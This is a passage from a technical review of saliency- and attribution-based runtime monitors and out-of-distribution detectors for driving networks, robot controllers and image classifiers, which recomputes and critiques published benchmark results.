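The shape $\kappa$ and the scale $\theta$ come from the data, and the threshold is the value that only 5% of the fitted distribution exceeds. With $\kappa = 4$ and $\theta = 0.5$, for example, normal scores average 2 and the threshold is about 3.9. Unlike conformal prediction, this method relies on an assumed distribution shape, so ThirdEye will raise more false alarms than intended if the real scores have a heavier tail than the Gamma curve. Even with a perfect fit, the 5% rate is high. With one-second windows, it means a false alarm about every 20 seconds of normal driving.

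### ThirdEye against a VAE on raw images

The test set contained 349 failures, all cases where the car left the track. About a third came from an undamaged network driving in unfamiliar conditions. It drove 21 laps in extreme conditions, such as night or snow with a darkened sky, and 30 in milder ones, with rain, fog or snow at ten levels of intensity. The other two thirds came from 20 laps in sunny weather by faulty versions of DAVE-2. A tool had given these versions realistic faults, for instance by training them on wrong labels. A monitor had to raise an alarm in a one-second window one, two or three seconds before the failure.

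The comparison monitor was SelfOracle, a VAE that some of the same researchers published in 2020. It scores camera images by their reconstruction error. ThirdEye's reconstruction-loss version is the fairest one to compare with it, because both use a VAE that compresses its input to two numbers. They differ mainly in whether that input is a saliency map or a camera image.

Recall in the table is the share of failures caught, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. F3 combines the two and gives recall much more weight:

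$$F_3 = \frac{10\, P R}{9P + R}$$

All the figures are percentages averaged over the three warning times, using the maximum score in each window. The last column applies the formula to the precision and recall in the same row.

| Failures | Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 as printed | F3 recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | ThirdEye | 27 | 89 | 79 | 72 |
| Extreme weather | SelfOracle | 23 | 87 | 33 | 68 |
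| Moderate weather | ThirdEye | 34 | 98 | 82 | 82 |
| Moderate weather | SelfOracle | 23 | 98 | 69 | 74 |
| Faulty networks | ThirdEye | 69 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Faulty networks | SelfOracle | 48 | 74 | 69 | 70 |

In unfamiliar weather, the two monitors caught almost the same share of failures. The weather laps contained about 119 failures, so a difference of two percentage points is at most two failures. ThirdEye's large gain in recall, from 74% to 100%, was on faulty networks. Its precision was higher in all three settings, by 4 to 21 points.

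Several printed F3 scores do not match the precision and recall beside them. SelfOracle's 33 in extreme weather should be about 68, and ThirdEye's 79 should be about 72. SelfOracle's score could be too low because it is an average of separate F3 scores for each lap. If precision varied widely between laps, that average would fall below the F3 calculated from average precision and recall. Averaging cannot explain why ThirdEye's score is too high, because it can only lower the score.

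The correction reduces ThirdEye's F3 improvement over SelfOracle in extreme weather from the 142% reported by Stocco and colleagues to 19%. Both figures are for the version that scores changes over time, which has a recomputed F3 of 81 against SelfOracle's 68. The slides for *ThirdEye* (2022) show the same overall F3 of 57 for SelfOracle, whereas the recomputed scores average 71.

The scoring method for each window also mattered more than the choice between maps and images. Using the mean score in each window lowered average recall from 96% to 60% for ThirdEye's reconstruction loss and from 86% to 61% for SelfOracle.

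The simplest of ThirdEye's scores, the plain average of the map, did nearly as well as the VAE. Its overall F3 was 83, compared with 85 for each of the other two scores. The average measures how sensitive the steering is to the image as a whole, but not where the influence lies. The locations that a saliency map is meant to show may therefore have added little.

### Why faulty networks are easier to catch

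SelfOracle's recall on faulty networks was 97% one second before the failure, but 70% at two seconds and 54% at three. This makes sense for a monitor that uses only images, since the view stays normal until the car drifts towards the edge of the track. In one example, a faulty network drove straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds earlier, while SelfOracle's passed its threshold only once the car was off the track.

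ThirdEye's recall on these networks was 100% at all three warning times, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Its threshold comes from the fault-free network's maps, so a faulty network's maps may exceed it in every frame. Stocco and colleagues suggest something similar, attributing the steady results to high uncertainty inside the faulty networks. They count false alarms on normal laps with the fault-free network, so a monitor that raised an alarm continuously during every faulty lap would get perfect recall without losing precision.

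Such a monitor would have detected that the network is bad, but it would not have predicted that the car was about to crash. A developer can identify a bad network by testing it before anyone drives with it. A monitor on the road is more useful if it can detect dangerous moments in a generally sound network, and the weather laps test this better.

### The retest with uncertainty-based monitors

ThirdEye and SelfOracle are the two existing monitors that lost to ensembles in the 2024 test by Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, which reused these simulations. Besides the ensembles, they tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off and treats the spread of its answers as the anomaly score. Grewal and colleagues report these F3 scores, again in percent and averaged over the three warning times:

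| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |

The order of the two older monitors reversed in unfamiliar weather, where SelfOracle was now far ahead. ThirdEye led only on faulty networks. In extreme weather, ThirdEye caught 94% of the failures and SelfOracle caught 95%, but only 19% of ThirdEye's alarms were correct, compared with 72% of SelfOracle's.

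Much of the change seems to come from how the researchers counted. The original test used windows of 15 frames, although the three sets of simulations ran at different frame rates. Grewal and colleagues used the actual frame rate of each simulation, which left 265 failures. They also tried five alarm thresholds for each monitor and kept the one that worked best on the test failures, which inflates every monitor's results in the table. SelfOracle did best at a stricter threshold, which probably accounts for part of its higher precision. Two of the three researchers had worked on both older monitors, so the retest is not independent, though it is hardly biased in ThirdEye's favour.

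The ensembles' success on faulty networks is surprising. Grewal and colleagues trained new, sound driving networks for the ensembles and apparently ran them on frames recorded during the faulty networks' laps. If so, the ensembles could react only to the car's unusual position on the road, not to the faults themselves, yet they scored 93 against ThirdEye's 84. The case for using saliency maps is therefore weaker than the original test suggested, even for faulty networks.

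The maps were also slow to compute. Without a graphics card, the ensemble of five took 2.5 ms per image and SelfOracle took 12.8 ms, while ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles. SmoothGrad with 20 copies needs 20 forward and 20 backward passes, while the small ensemble needs five forward passes. That difference should make SmoothGrad roughly eight times slower, so much of the gap probably comes from the software. Neither test tried ThirdEye with the faster VisualBackProp.

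### Newer networks and real vehicles

Most recent networks are transformers, which already compute attention weights, numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes to a processing step. A monitor can read these weights with little extra computation, although researchers disagree about how well they explain a network's output.

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, used such weights to monitor four robot-control networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output arm movements. Their monitor works as follows:

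1. Weight the attention by its influence on the predicted action, similarly to Grad-CAM, and scale the map so that it adds up to 1.
2. Add up the map within the outline of each object. If $a_p$ is the attention on patch $p$ and $c_{p,o}$ is the fraction of the patch that object $o$ covers, the object's share is $s_o = \sum_p a_p c_{p,o}$.
3. Reduce the shares to four numbers: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the robot's gripper. Take the square root of each.
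4. Compare the sequence of these numbers with one from a successful run, stretching time where needed so that a slow run does not count as an anomaly.
5. Stop the robot if the mismatch stays above a threshold for three seconds.

Suppose the bowl and plate together get 60% of the attention and the stove gets 15%. The square roots are 0.77 and 0.39. If the attention then shifts to 25% for the bowl and plate and 50% for the stove, the square roots become 0.50 and 0.71, a total change of about 0.59. ThirdEye's average score would not change, because the map's total is the same. Grouping by role also makes maps comparable across tasks, since "the objects named in the instruction" can include a bowl in one task and a wine bottle in another.

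The monitor stopped 87% to 100% of failed runs, depending on the network, and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful ones. Each run lasted at most 20 seconds, so a plain time limit would also end every failed run. The monitor's benefit is that it stops them sooner, which saved 39% to 72% of the time spent on failing runs. Each network had roughly 60 to 120 successful runs, so each false-stop rate represents only about two to six runs.

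All of the experiments took place in simulation. The runs used to score the monitor covered ten familiar kitchen tasks with reworded instructions, so the images were not out-of-distribution in the usual sense. As with ThirdEye, the strong result is for detecting when a network is doing the wrong thing.

A related method has run on a physical robot. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a monitor that detects when a navigating robot has left its path. The monitor measures the entropy of a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that each produce their own set of weights over the input. Entropy is high when the weights are spread evenly and low when they concentrate on a few places. When the monitor detects a deviation, a separate controller takes the robot back along its route. This does not reset the network's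 internal context, so the network may make the same mistake again.

For road vehicles, the closest case appears to be a prototype car from RWTH Aachen University, described in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models* (Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026). The car computes attention maps in real time for a network that detects objects from laser-scanner data. Detection took 24.4 ms per frame on average on a powerful graphics card. A dashboard screen shows the operator the maps and a separate estimate of the network's uncertainty, but the maps do not trigger an alarm. When a version with cameras was tested on recorded drives, hiding the regions with the most attention lowered the detection score much faster than hiding random ones.

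## Do attribution patterns separate unfamiliar images in image-classification benchmarks?

Attribution patterns separate unfamiliar images when those images look very different from the training data, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. When the unfamiliar images resemble the training data, the advantage over simpler detectors shrinks, and sometimes the simpler detectors do better. Most of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2023, and the comparison tables of 2025 and 2026 omit nearly all attribution-based scores.

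Classifiers suit this kind of detector better than steering networks do, because a change to the image either changes the predicted class or leaves it the same, and each class has its own saliency map. The scores below use these properties at different depths, from the pixels to the network's weights, and the deeper ones are hardly saliency maps.

### Deleting the most influential pixels

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, test whether a label survives when influential pixels go missing. They argue that a wrong label often rests on a few strong features, so it changes as soon as those disappear. The method has four steps:

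1. Compute an attribution $A_j$ for every pixel value $x_j$, for example with integrated gradients and a black baseline.
2. Turn the attributions into probabilities:

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

3. Make many copies of the image, and in each copy set pixel $j$ to black with probability $P_j$.
4. Classify the copies. The confidence is the fraction that keep the original label, and a low confidence suggests an unfamiliar image.

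With integrated gradients and a black baseline, dividing the attribution of input $x_j$ by $x_j$ gives the average gradient along the path. In the capped sum $f = \min(1, a + b)$ with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, the attributions are 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing each by its input gives 0.5, so each copy loses each input with probability 0.5. If the label is "car" whenever the output is at least 0.75, a copy keeps the label only if it keeps $a$, so the confidence is 0.5.

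In the procedure as printed, the deletion probabilities add up to 1, so each copy loses one pixel on average, which would rarely change a photograph's label. The code presumably deletes far more, since an illustration in the same work masks the top 4% of attributions.

The benchmark results were modest. On a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 70% of the digits had a confidence above 0.85, compared with 19% of clothing pictures and 26% of letters. A detector with its threshold at 0.85 would raise a false alarm on 30% of the digits and miss about a fifth of the clothing. Jha and colleagues report no AUROC, but that single threshold corresponds to one of about 0.76, which is poor for separating clothing from digits. Confidence did fall along with accuracy when the digits were rotated, which matters more for a safety monitor. On ImageNet, they tested only deliberately altered images.

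The method needs no training data, calibration set or second network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that developers also don't have to recalibrate it after retraining the network, but that they would have to justify the accuracy of the attributions, and that a system would probably need a separate monitor for its environment.

### Comparing the maps of different classes

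Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, compute one saliency map for each class and check how well the maps agree. Let $L_i$ be the training loss that the network would incur if class $i$ were the right answer. The map for class $i$ keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and the cosine similarity compares two maps:

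$$s_i = \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_i(x)\big), \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{s_i \cdot s_j}{\lVert s_i \rVert \, \lVert s_j \rVert}$$

With signs alone, the similarity is the fraction of pixels where the maps agree minus the fraction where they disagree. Two maps that agree on three pixels out of four have a similarity of 0.5.

For a correctly classified image, the maps of all the wrong classes tend to be similar to each other and opposite to the map of the predicted class. For an unfamiliar image, they are less similar to each other. Schwinn and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss, because a correctly classified image lies near a minimum of the loss for its own class and an unfamiliar image usually doesn't.

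Some of the pattern follows from the network's confidence alone. If $S_j$ is the raw score of class $j$ and $p_j$ its softmax probability, then

$$\nabla L_i = \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j - \nabla S_i$$

When the network is nearly certain of class $k$, the map for each wrong class $i$ is approximately $\nabla S_k - \nabla S_i$. The shared term $\nabla S_k$ makes these maps more similar. When all classes are equally likely, the gradients sum to zero, so they cannot all agree. Confidence does not fully explain the method's results, however, because the method also detected many images on which the softmax detector failed badly.

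The detector splits the pairs of classes into those that include the predicted class and those that don't, which gives groups of 9 and 36 pairs when there are ten classes. It summarises each group by five statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation, and passes the ten numbers to a simple outlier detector fitted to correctly classified training images.

The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each detector flagged, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, rescales the raw scores and slightly alters the image. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of each class.

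| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gradient analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 55.0 | 69.4 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 77.2 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 6.7 | 23.3 | 86.2 | 83.5 |

In 2021 the gradient analysis was competitive, but Mahalanobis did better on both CIFAR sets. Mahalanobis needed tuning on unfamiliar and altered images, however, and the gradient analysis did not. Schwinn and colleagues report AUROCs of 96% to 99.5% for the image datasets, but these pool unfamiliar images with noise, rotations and attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well the method detects unfamiliar images alone. Each network was also tested on only one set of real unfamiliar images, and none of these sets resembled the training data.

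Computing one map per class takes a lot of computation with 100 classes, but using only the five most likely classes lowered the pooled AUROC on CIFAR-100 only from 98.0% to 97.7%.

### Gradients at inner layers

In *GAIA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed that a classifier's saliency map usually highlights the object in a familiar image but can look meaningless for an unfamiliar one. Their detector has two versions, both of which use the gradients of the output with respect to feature maps inside the network. Grad-CAM starts from the same gradients, but the detector doesn't go on to compute a saliency map.

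GAIA-Z counts gradients that are exactly zero. A ReLU with an output of zero also blocks the gradient, so a position in a feature map has a zero gradient if every path from it to the class score is blocked. Unfamiliar images have far fewer such zeros than familiar ones, which Chen, Li and colleagues call zero-deflation. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, with $W \times H$ positions, the method computes the fraction of non-zero gradients. It then combines the fractions from all channels and layers into one anomaly score:

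$$\epsilon_{kl} = \frac{1}{WH}\left|\left\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{kl}_{ij}} \neq 0\right\}\right|, \qquad \text{score} = \sqrt{\sum_{k,l} \epsilon_{kl}^2}$$

If two channels have non-zero gradients at 25% and 50% of their positions, the score is 0.56. At 75% and 100%, it is 1.25.

Chen, Li and colleagues support this with a proof that a feature gets zero attribution if its gradient is zero throughout the analysis. But GAIA-Z checks the gradient only at the image itself, where a zero can mean either that the feature is irrelevant or that the network is saturated, as in the capped sum. GAIA-Z treats these cases alike.

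GAIA-A uses the average gradient of each channel, which is the weight that Grad-CAM gives to the channel. On unfamiliar images these averages are noisier and contain more extreme values. The method divides them by a second quantity:

$$\epsilon_{kl} = \frac{|\bar{g}_{kl}|}{\sqrt{|\bar{g}_{\text{last}}|}}$$

Here $\bar{g}_{kl}$ is the average gradient from the last feature map back to channel $k$ of layer $l$, and $\bar{g}_{\text{last}}$ is the average gradient of $\sum_c \log p_c$, the sum of the log-probabilities, at the last feature map.

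The denominator is largely a measure of confidence. With $C$ classes, the derivative of $\sum_c \log p_c$ with respect to the raw score of class $c$ is $1 - C p_c$. If four classes have raw scores of 8, 2, 2 and 2, the derivatives are about −2.97, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. If the four scores are equal, the derivatives are all zero. A confident prediction therefore tends to raise the denominator and lower the anomaly score, so GAIA-A is partly a confidence detector. Both parts contribute, since the FPR95 on ImageNet was 56.7% with the numerator alone, 67.0% with the denominator alone and 37.4% with both.

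### Is GAIA still an input attribution?

Attribution patterns separate unfamiliar images in these benchmarks only in a loose sense. GAIA attributes the output to features in the middle of the network rather than to pixels, and both versions discard the positions of those attributions. GAIA-Z would give the same score if all the non-zero gradients moved from the object to the background. ThirdEye's plain average, used in driving, would not change after such a shift either.

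Chen, Li and colleagues ran GAIA on each of the four blocks of layers separately, and the results suggest that attributions close to the pixels are the least useful. On CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z had an FPR95 of 57% using only the first block and 6% using only the last. On ImageNet, its AUROC using only the first block was 49.6%, about chance. GAIA's success is therefore weak evidence that detectors using pixel-level saliency maps work.

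### What GAIA achieved in 2023

The table shows average FPR95 in percent, where lower is better. The unfamiliar images came from five datasets for the CIFAR networks and four for ImageNet. The best rival was ODIN, ASH (which prunes and reshapes internal activations), ReAct (which caps unusually large activations) or KNN (which measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space).

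| Familiar images | Network | Softmax | Best rival | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 50.6 | 26.4 (ASH) | 3.3 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet40 | 46.3 | 37.1 (ODIN) | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 | 82.8 | 74.5 (ReAct) | 29.1 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet40 | 81.3 | 66.1 (KNN) | 38.6 | 36.3 |
| ImageNet | BiT-S | 77.0 | 32.2 (ASH) | 52.9 | 37.4 |

GAIA did very well on CIFAR, but on ImageNet ASH beat both versions, GAIA-A and GAIA-Z. GAIA requires a choice of layers, although Chen, Li and colleagues say that it has no settings to tune while ASH needs careful tuning. On ImageNet they used only the last block. With all four blocks, GAIA-A's FPR95 rises from 37.4% to 42.4% and GAIA-Z's from 52.9% to 63.3%.

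The averages also combine very different results across datasets. For the WideResNet40 trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z let through 15% of house numbers but 87% of images from TinyImageNet, which contains everyday objects much like those in CIFAR-100. The softmax detector let through 77% of the TinyImageNet images and GAIA-A 53%, so the weakness comes from counting zeros and isn't shared by every method that uses inner gradients.

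*NERO* (2025) found a similar pattern in medical images taken inside the digestive tract. Relevance was strong and focused around anatomical landmarks for familiar images, but weaker and more diffuse for unfamiliar ones.

### Gradients of the weights

Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, estimate how much the network would have to change to fit an image. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to decide how to change them, and an unfamiliar image should demand a larger change. At run time nobody knows the right label, so they use a "confounding label" that marks several classes as correct at once. Their default marks all $N$ classes. The loss is then

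$$J = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat{y}_i$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$. The method computes the squared size of the gradient for each set of weights, $\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} J \rVert^2$, and feeds the list to a small network trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

Each number describes a whole set of weights rather than a region of the image, so this is not an input attribution, even at the level of inner features.

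The method's AUROC on a ResNet was 99.9% when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set and house numbers were the unfamiliar one. When the unfamiliar set was CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much like those of CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 85.8%, below the softmax detector's 87.7%. The gap was wider on a DenseNet, where the method scored 82.1% and the softmax detector 87.9%. Overall, the method had a higher AUROC than all its rivals in 17 of 24 comparisons.

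The comparison was uneven, however. Lee and colleagues trained a separate detector for each pair of datasets, using samples from the unfamiliar set they tested it on. The softmax detector used no unfamiliar images before testing.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested an earlier gradient method by two of the same researchers, using random noise instead of real outliers. Its average AUROC on ImageNet was 78.3%, about the same as the softmax detector's 79.3%. The later method's use of real outliers therefore probably accounts for much of its success.

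In the same work, the method also distinguished very slightly brightened CIFAR-10 images from the originals with 98.5% accuracy. Whether this is a success or a problem depends on what the detector is for. By the standard of Guérin and colleagues, many of those detections would be needless alarms.

Lee and colleagues found that the gap in gradient size between familiar and unfamiliar images was largest for a network trained on MNIST and smaller for networks trained on more varied images. If that trend continues, the gap would be smallest in networks trained on very large datasets.

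### Heatmaps that a network learns to draw

The heatmaps in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hornauer and Belagiannis, 2023) estimate how an image differs from the most similar image in the training data. They look like saliency maps but don't show which pixels influenced the classifier.

They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the decoder, to draw the heatmaps:

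1. Take an image from a large collection of outliers and record the classifier's label and internal features for it.
2. Among the familiar training images with that label, find the one with the closest features.
3. Subtract the outlier from that image, pixel by pixel. The difference is the heatmap that the decoder should produce.
4. For familiar images, the target heatmap is zero everywhere.
5. Train the decoder to produce these heatmaps from the classifier's features and label.

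The anomaly score is the average strength of the predicted heatmap $\hat{h}$, taking the largest absolute value $\max_c |\hat{h}_{j,c}|$ over the three colour channels at each of the $WH$ pixels:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{WH} \sum_{j} \max_c |\hat{h}_{j,c}|$$

The heatmap could therefore highlight a sky of an unusual colour even if the classifier ignores skies. The decoder receives only the features and the label, not the image, so the heatmap is a reconstruction of where the differences probably are. In this respect it is closer to a VAE's reconstruction error than to integrated gradients.

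On networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method beat all its rivals. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, for example, its FPR95 was 15.4%, compared with 36.5% for ReAct, the next best. On Tiny ImageNet it roughly tied with ReAct, with a slightly lower AUROC (85.3% against 85.5%) but a better FPR95. However, the decoder trained on 10,000 outlier images for the CIFAR networks and 20,000 for Tiny ImageNet, while the rival detectors trained on none. Hornauer and Belagiannis found that performance dropped considerably with fewer than 10,000 outliers, especially for one of the two architectures. The results show that training on outliers helps, but not how much the heatmaps themselves add.

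### Comparison tables of 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use OpenOOD, a benchmark that separates near shifts, where the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones, from far shifts, where they don't. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its method with 22 others on this benchmark, but includes none of the five approaches above.

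*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) gives an idea of the current standard. The table shows the AUROC of five simple detectors on an ImageNet network. The energy score combines all the raw class scores, GEN measures how spread out the class probabilities are, and ViM combines the class scores with unusual directions in the features.

| Detector | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
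|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.9 | 84.4 | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| Energy | 77.0 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 85.8 |
| GEN | 80.6 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 89.1 |
| KNN | 75.1 | 87.7 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| ViM | 76.5 | 90.2 | 99.3 | 89.4 |

In 2023, GAIA-A scored 93.5 on iNaturalist and 92.7 on Textures, while GAIA-Z scored 84.2 and 97.9. The networks differ, so these scores can't be used to rank the detectors. Still, GAIA-Z's Textures score is higher than any in the table, and GAIA-A's iNaturalist score is no better than the plain softmax score here. Chen, Li and colleagues did not test on either near set. On one of them, SSB-hard, even GEN misses more than two thirds of the images at the usual threshold.

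At least one later paper, *GradPCA* (2025), tested both versions of GAIA on a ResNet-34. GAIA-Z had the lowest FPR95 of all the methods, 4.4%, when the unfamiliar images were house numbers. It is still strong on the kind of far shift where it did best in 2023.

Of the methods researchers regularly include in benchmarks, GradNorm is the closest to these scores, since it also takes the gradients of the weights for a target spread over all the classes. In *BootOOD* (2025), its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 53.8% for near shifts and 58.6% for far ones, barely better than chance. GradNorm treats large gradients as a sign of a familiar image, whereas Lee and colleagues found larger gradients for unfamiliar images. Unlike a fixed rule, a detector trained on outliers can learn which of these patterns holds for a given network.

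Rankings also change a lot between set-ups. ASH had an average AUROC of 94.4% on CIFAR-10 in the GAIA tests, but only 78.4% on far shifts in *BootOOD*. GAIA's large 2023 lead might also shrink or grow on another network, so it needs retesting before anyone relies on it.

Some newer work uses gradients to change the network's features instead of scoring them. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, take the gradient of the predicted class score at a late layer and set the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero. If $F$ is the original feature vector, $F'$ the changed one and $y$ the vector of class scores, a linear approximation gives the new scores without running the later layers again:

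$$y' \approx y + (\nabla_F\, y)^{\top}(F' - F)$$

The method then computes the energy score from $y'$. The idea is that an unfamiliar image often gets its high score from a few accidental features, much as Jha and colleagues argued about pixels. On a DenseNet, its average FPR95 was 7.9% for CIFAR-10 and 23.2% for CIFAR-100, compared with 15.1% and 41.4% for ASH. Gu and colleagues did not include GAIA in this comparison.

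Transformers are the largest gap in the evidence. Chen, Li and colleagues say that GAIA performs worse on them but give no figures. They blame the way transformers encode position, which makes attribution difficult. GAIA-Z probably also suffers because most vision transformers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, so their gradients are almost never exactly zero and it has few zeros to count. The attribution-based confidence metric is older than vision transformers, and the experiments on gradient analysis, confounding labels and learned heatmaps all used convolutional networks.

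Some detectors that don't need attributions have been tested on transformers. *GHOST* (2025), which assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, reports AUROCs of 80.8% on near shifts and 90.8% on far shifts for the transformer ViT-B/16, and 85.0% and 91.1% for Swin-T, another transformer. The papers that introduced the attribution scores include no transformer results to compare with these.

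## Can saliency maps supply the outliers that a detector is trained on?

Saliency maps can supply the outliers, and detectors trained this way do well on image-classification benchmarks. But the maps may contribute little, because in the most direct test, hiding a random part of each training image worked almost as well as hiding the part the map marked as important.

Methods that learn from outliers, such as Hornauer and Belagiannis's heatmaps, need thousands of them, and no collection covers every input a network might receive. Object-detection systems have long used images of background clutter as training outliers. However, *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) notes that when a dataset has 1,000 or more classes, it is very hard to find background images that contain none of them. Saliency maps can be used to make outliers from the training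 images instead. A map marks the part of an image that makes it a picture of, say, a dog, and removing that part leaves an image that the classifier should reject.

### Key feature replacement

Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the most useful outliers are close to the training data, because distant ones are too easy for a detector to learn to reject. One hard case is a familiar background without a familiar object. A network they trained on CIFAR-10 labelled CIFAR-100 pictures of the sea as ships with an average confidence of about 0.6. For an image that belongs to none of the ten classes, the confidence in each class should be about 0.1.

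Their method makes one artificial outlier from each training image:

1. Compute a map $A$ of the image with Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, at the last convolutional block. Its values run from 0 to 1.
2. Erase every pixel with a value of at least $\lambda = 0.3$.
3. Fill the hole by spreading the colours at its edge inwards.
4. During training, replace the filled image half of the time with a crop from the area farthest from the hole, enlarged to full size.

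The erasing step multiplies the image by a mask:

$$\tilde{x} = x \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_{ij} \ge \lambda \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a row of five pixels has brightness (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6) and saliency values (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2). The method replaces the two dark pixels, which might belong to a black dog, with values between 0.5 and 0.6.

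A small rejection network then learns to separate the original images from the altered ones using the classifier's internal features. The classifier doesn't change, so its accuracy on accepted images stays the same. Unlike Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors, this one needs no saliency maps at run time. It needs them only for training images, on which the classifier is usually reliable.

The table shows the average AUROC over six sets of unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure trains on a large separate collection of natural images.

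| Familiar images | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Key feature replacement | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0 | 83.0 | 86.1 | 93.1 | 84.6 |
| STL-10 | 74.4 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 88.8 | not reported |

These are strong results for a method that uses no real outliers. But four of the six unfamiliar sets contain scenes, such as rooms and landscapes, that look much like backgrounds with the object removed. The method also did well on house numbers, but on textures the detector for STL-10 failed to flag 76% of the images, compared with 32% for Mahalanobis.

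### How much the map adds

Kim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time. The random masks covered 25% to 50% of each image.

| Altered images used for training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random area blanked out | 95.16 | 83.35 |
| Area chosen by the map blanked out | 95.30 | 84.28 |
| Same, with the hole filled | 96.33 | 87.76 |
| Same, with crops | 97.03 | 89.50 |

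Choosing the area with the saliency map added 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on STL-10, while filling the hole added 1.03 and 3.48. A blank patch is probably easy to recognise whatever it hides, which would explain why its position hardly matters. The map might matter more once the hole is filled, because a randomly placed hole could leave most of the object visible in a picture that otherwise looks normal. Kim and colleagues did not test random holes with filling, so it is unknown how much the full method depends on the map.

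A bad saliency map can make detection worse. With SmoothGrad and all the other steps in place, the AUROC on STL-10 was 79.25, lower than with random blank patches. SmoothGrad's maps are fine-grained, so thresholding them probably leaves the object recognisable, with scattered holes. Among the class activation methods, the choice of layer mattered far more than the formula. Averaged over the three familiar sets, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM all scored between 92.8 and 92.9 at the last block and between 90.9 and 91.6 at the first.

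### Background positions in the feature map

Other methods leave the image intact and look for background inside the network. Many classifiers average the last feature map over its $n$ positions and pass the result to one final layer. Applying that layer to each position separately gives a score for each class at each position. If $z_j$ is the feature vector at position $j$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the final layer's weights and offset for class $c$, these scores average to the ordinary class score:

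$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(w_c \cdot z_j + b_c\big) = w_c \cdot \bar{z} + b_c$$

The grid of scores is therefore a saliency map. For this type of network, Grad-CAM gives the same map apart from offset, scale and the removal of negative values.

*Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data* (Pei, 2023) uses softmax to convert the class scores at each position into probabilities. Positions where the true class has a probability below 5% become outliers, those where it is above 95% become in-distribution examples, and the rest go in neither group. An extra output learns to separate the two groups while the classifier trains. On ImageNet, the method's average FPR95 was 31.9%, compared with 67.0% for the softmax detector.

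The classifier trains at the same time, so its accuracy can drop. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight of the outlier task from 1 to 1.5 lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 91.4% and worsened detection. The method also did less well on ImageNet-O, a set of images that tend to fool classifiers, where it let through 80% of these images, compared with 73% for ReAct.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, select positions in the same way but use them differently. A position counts as background if the true class gets a probability below 0.1 on CIFAR-10, or below 0.01 on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These thresholds equal the probability of a random guess among 10 or 100 classes. Further training then shrinks the background feature vectors, with a penalty added to the usual classification loss:

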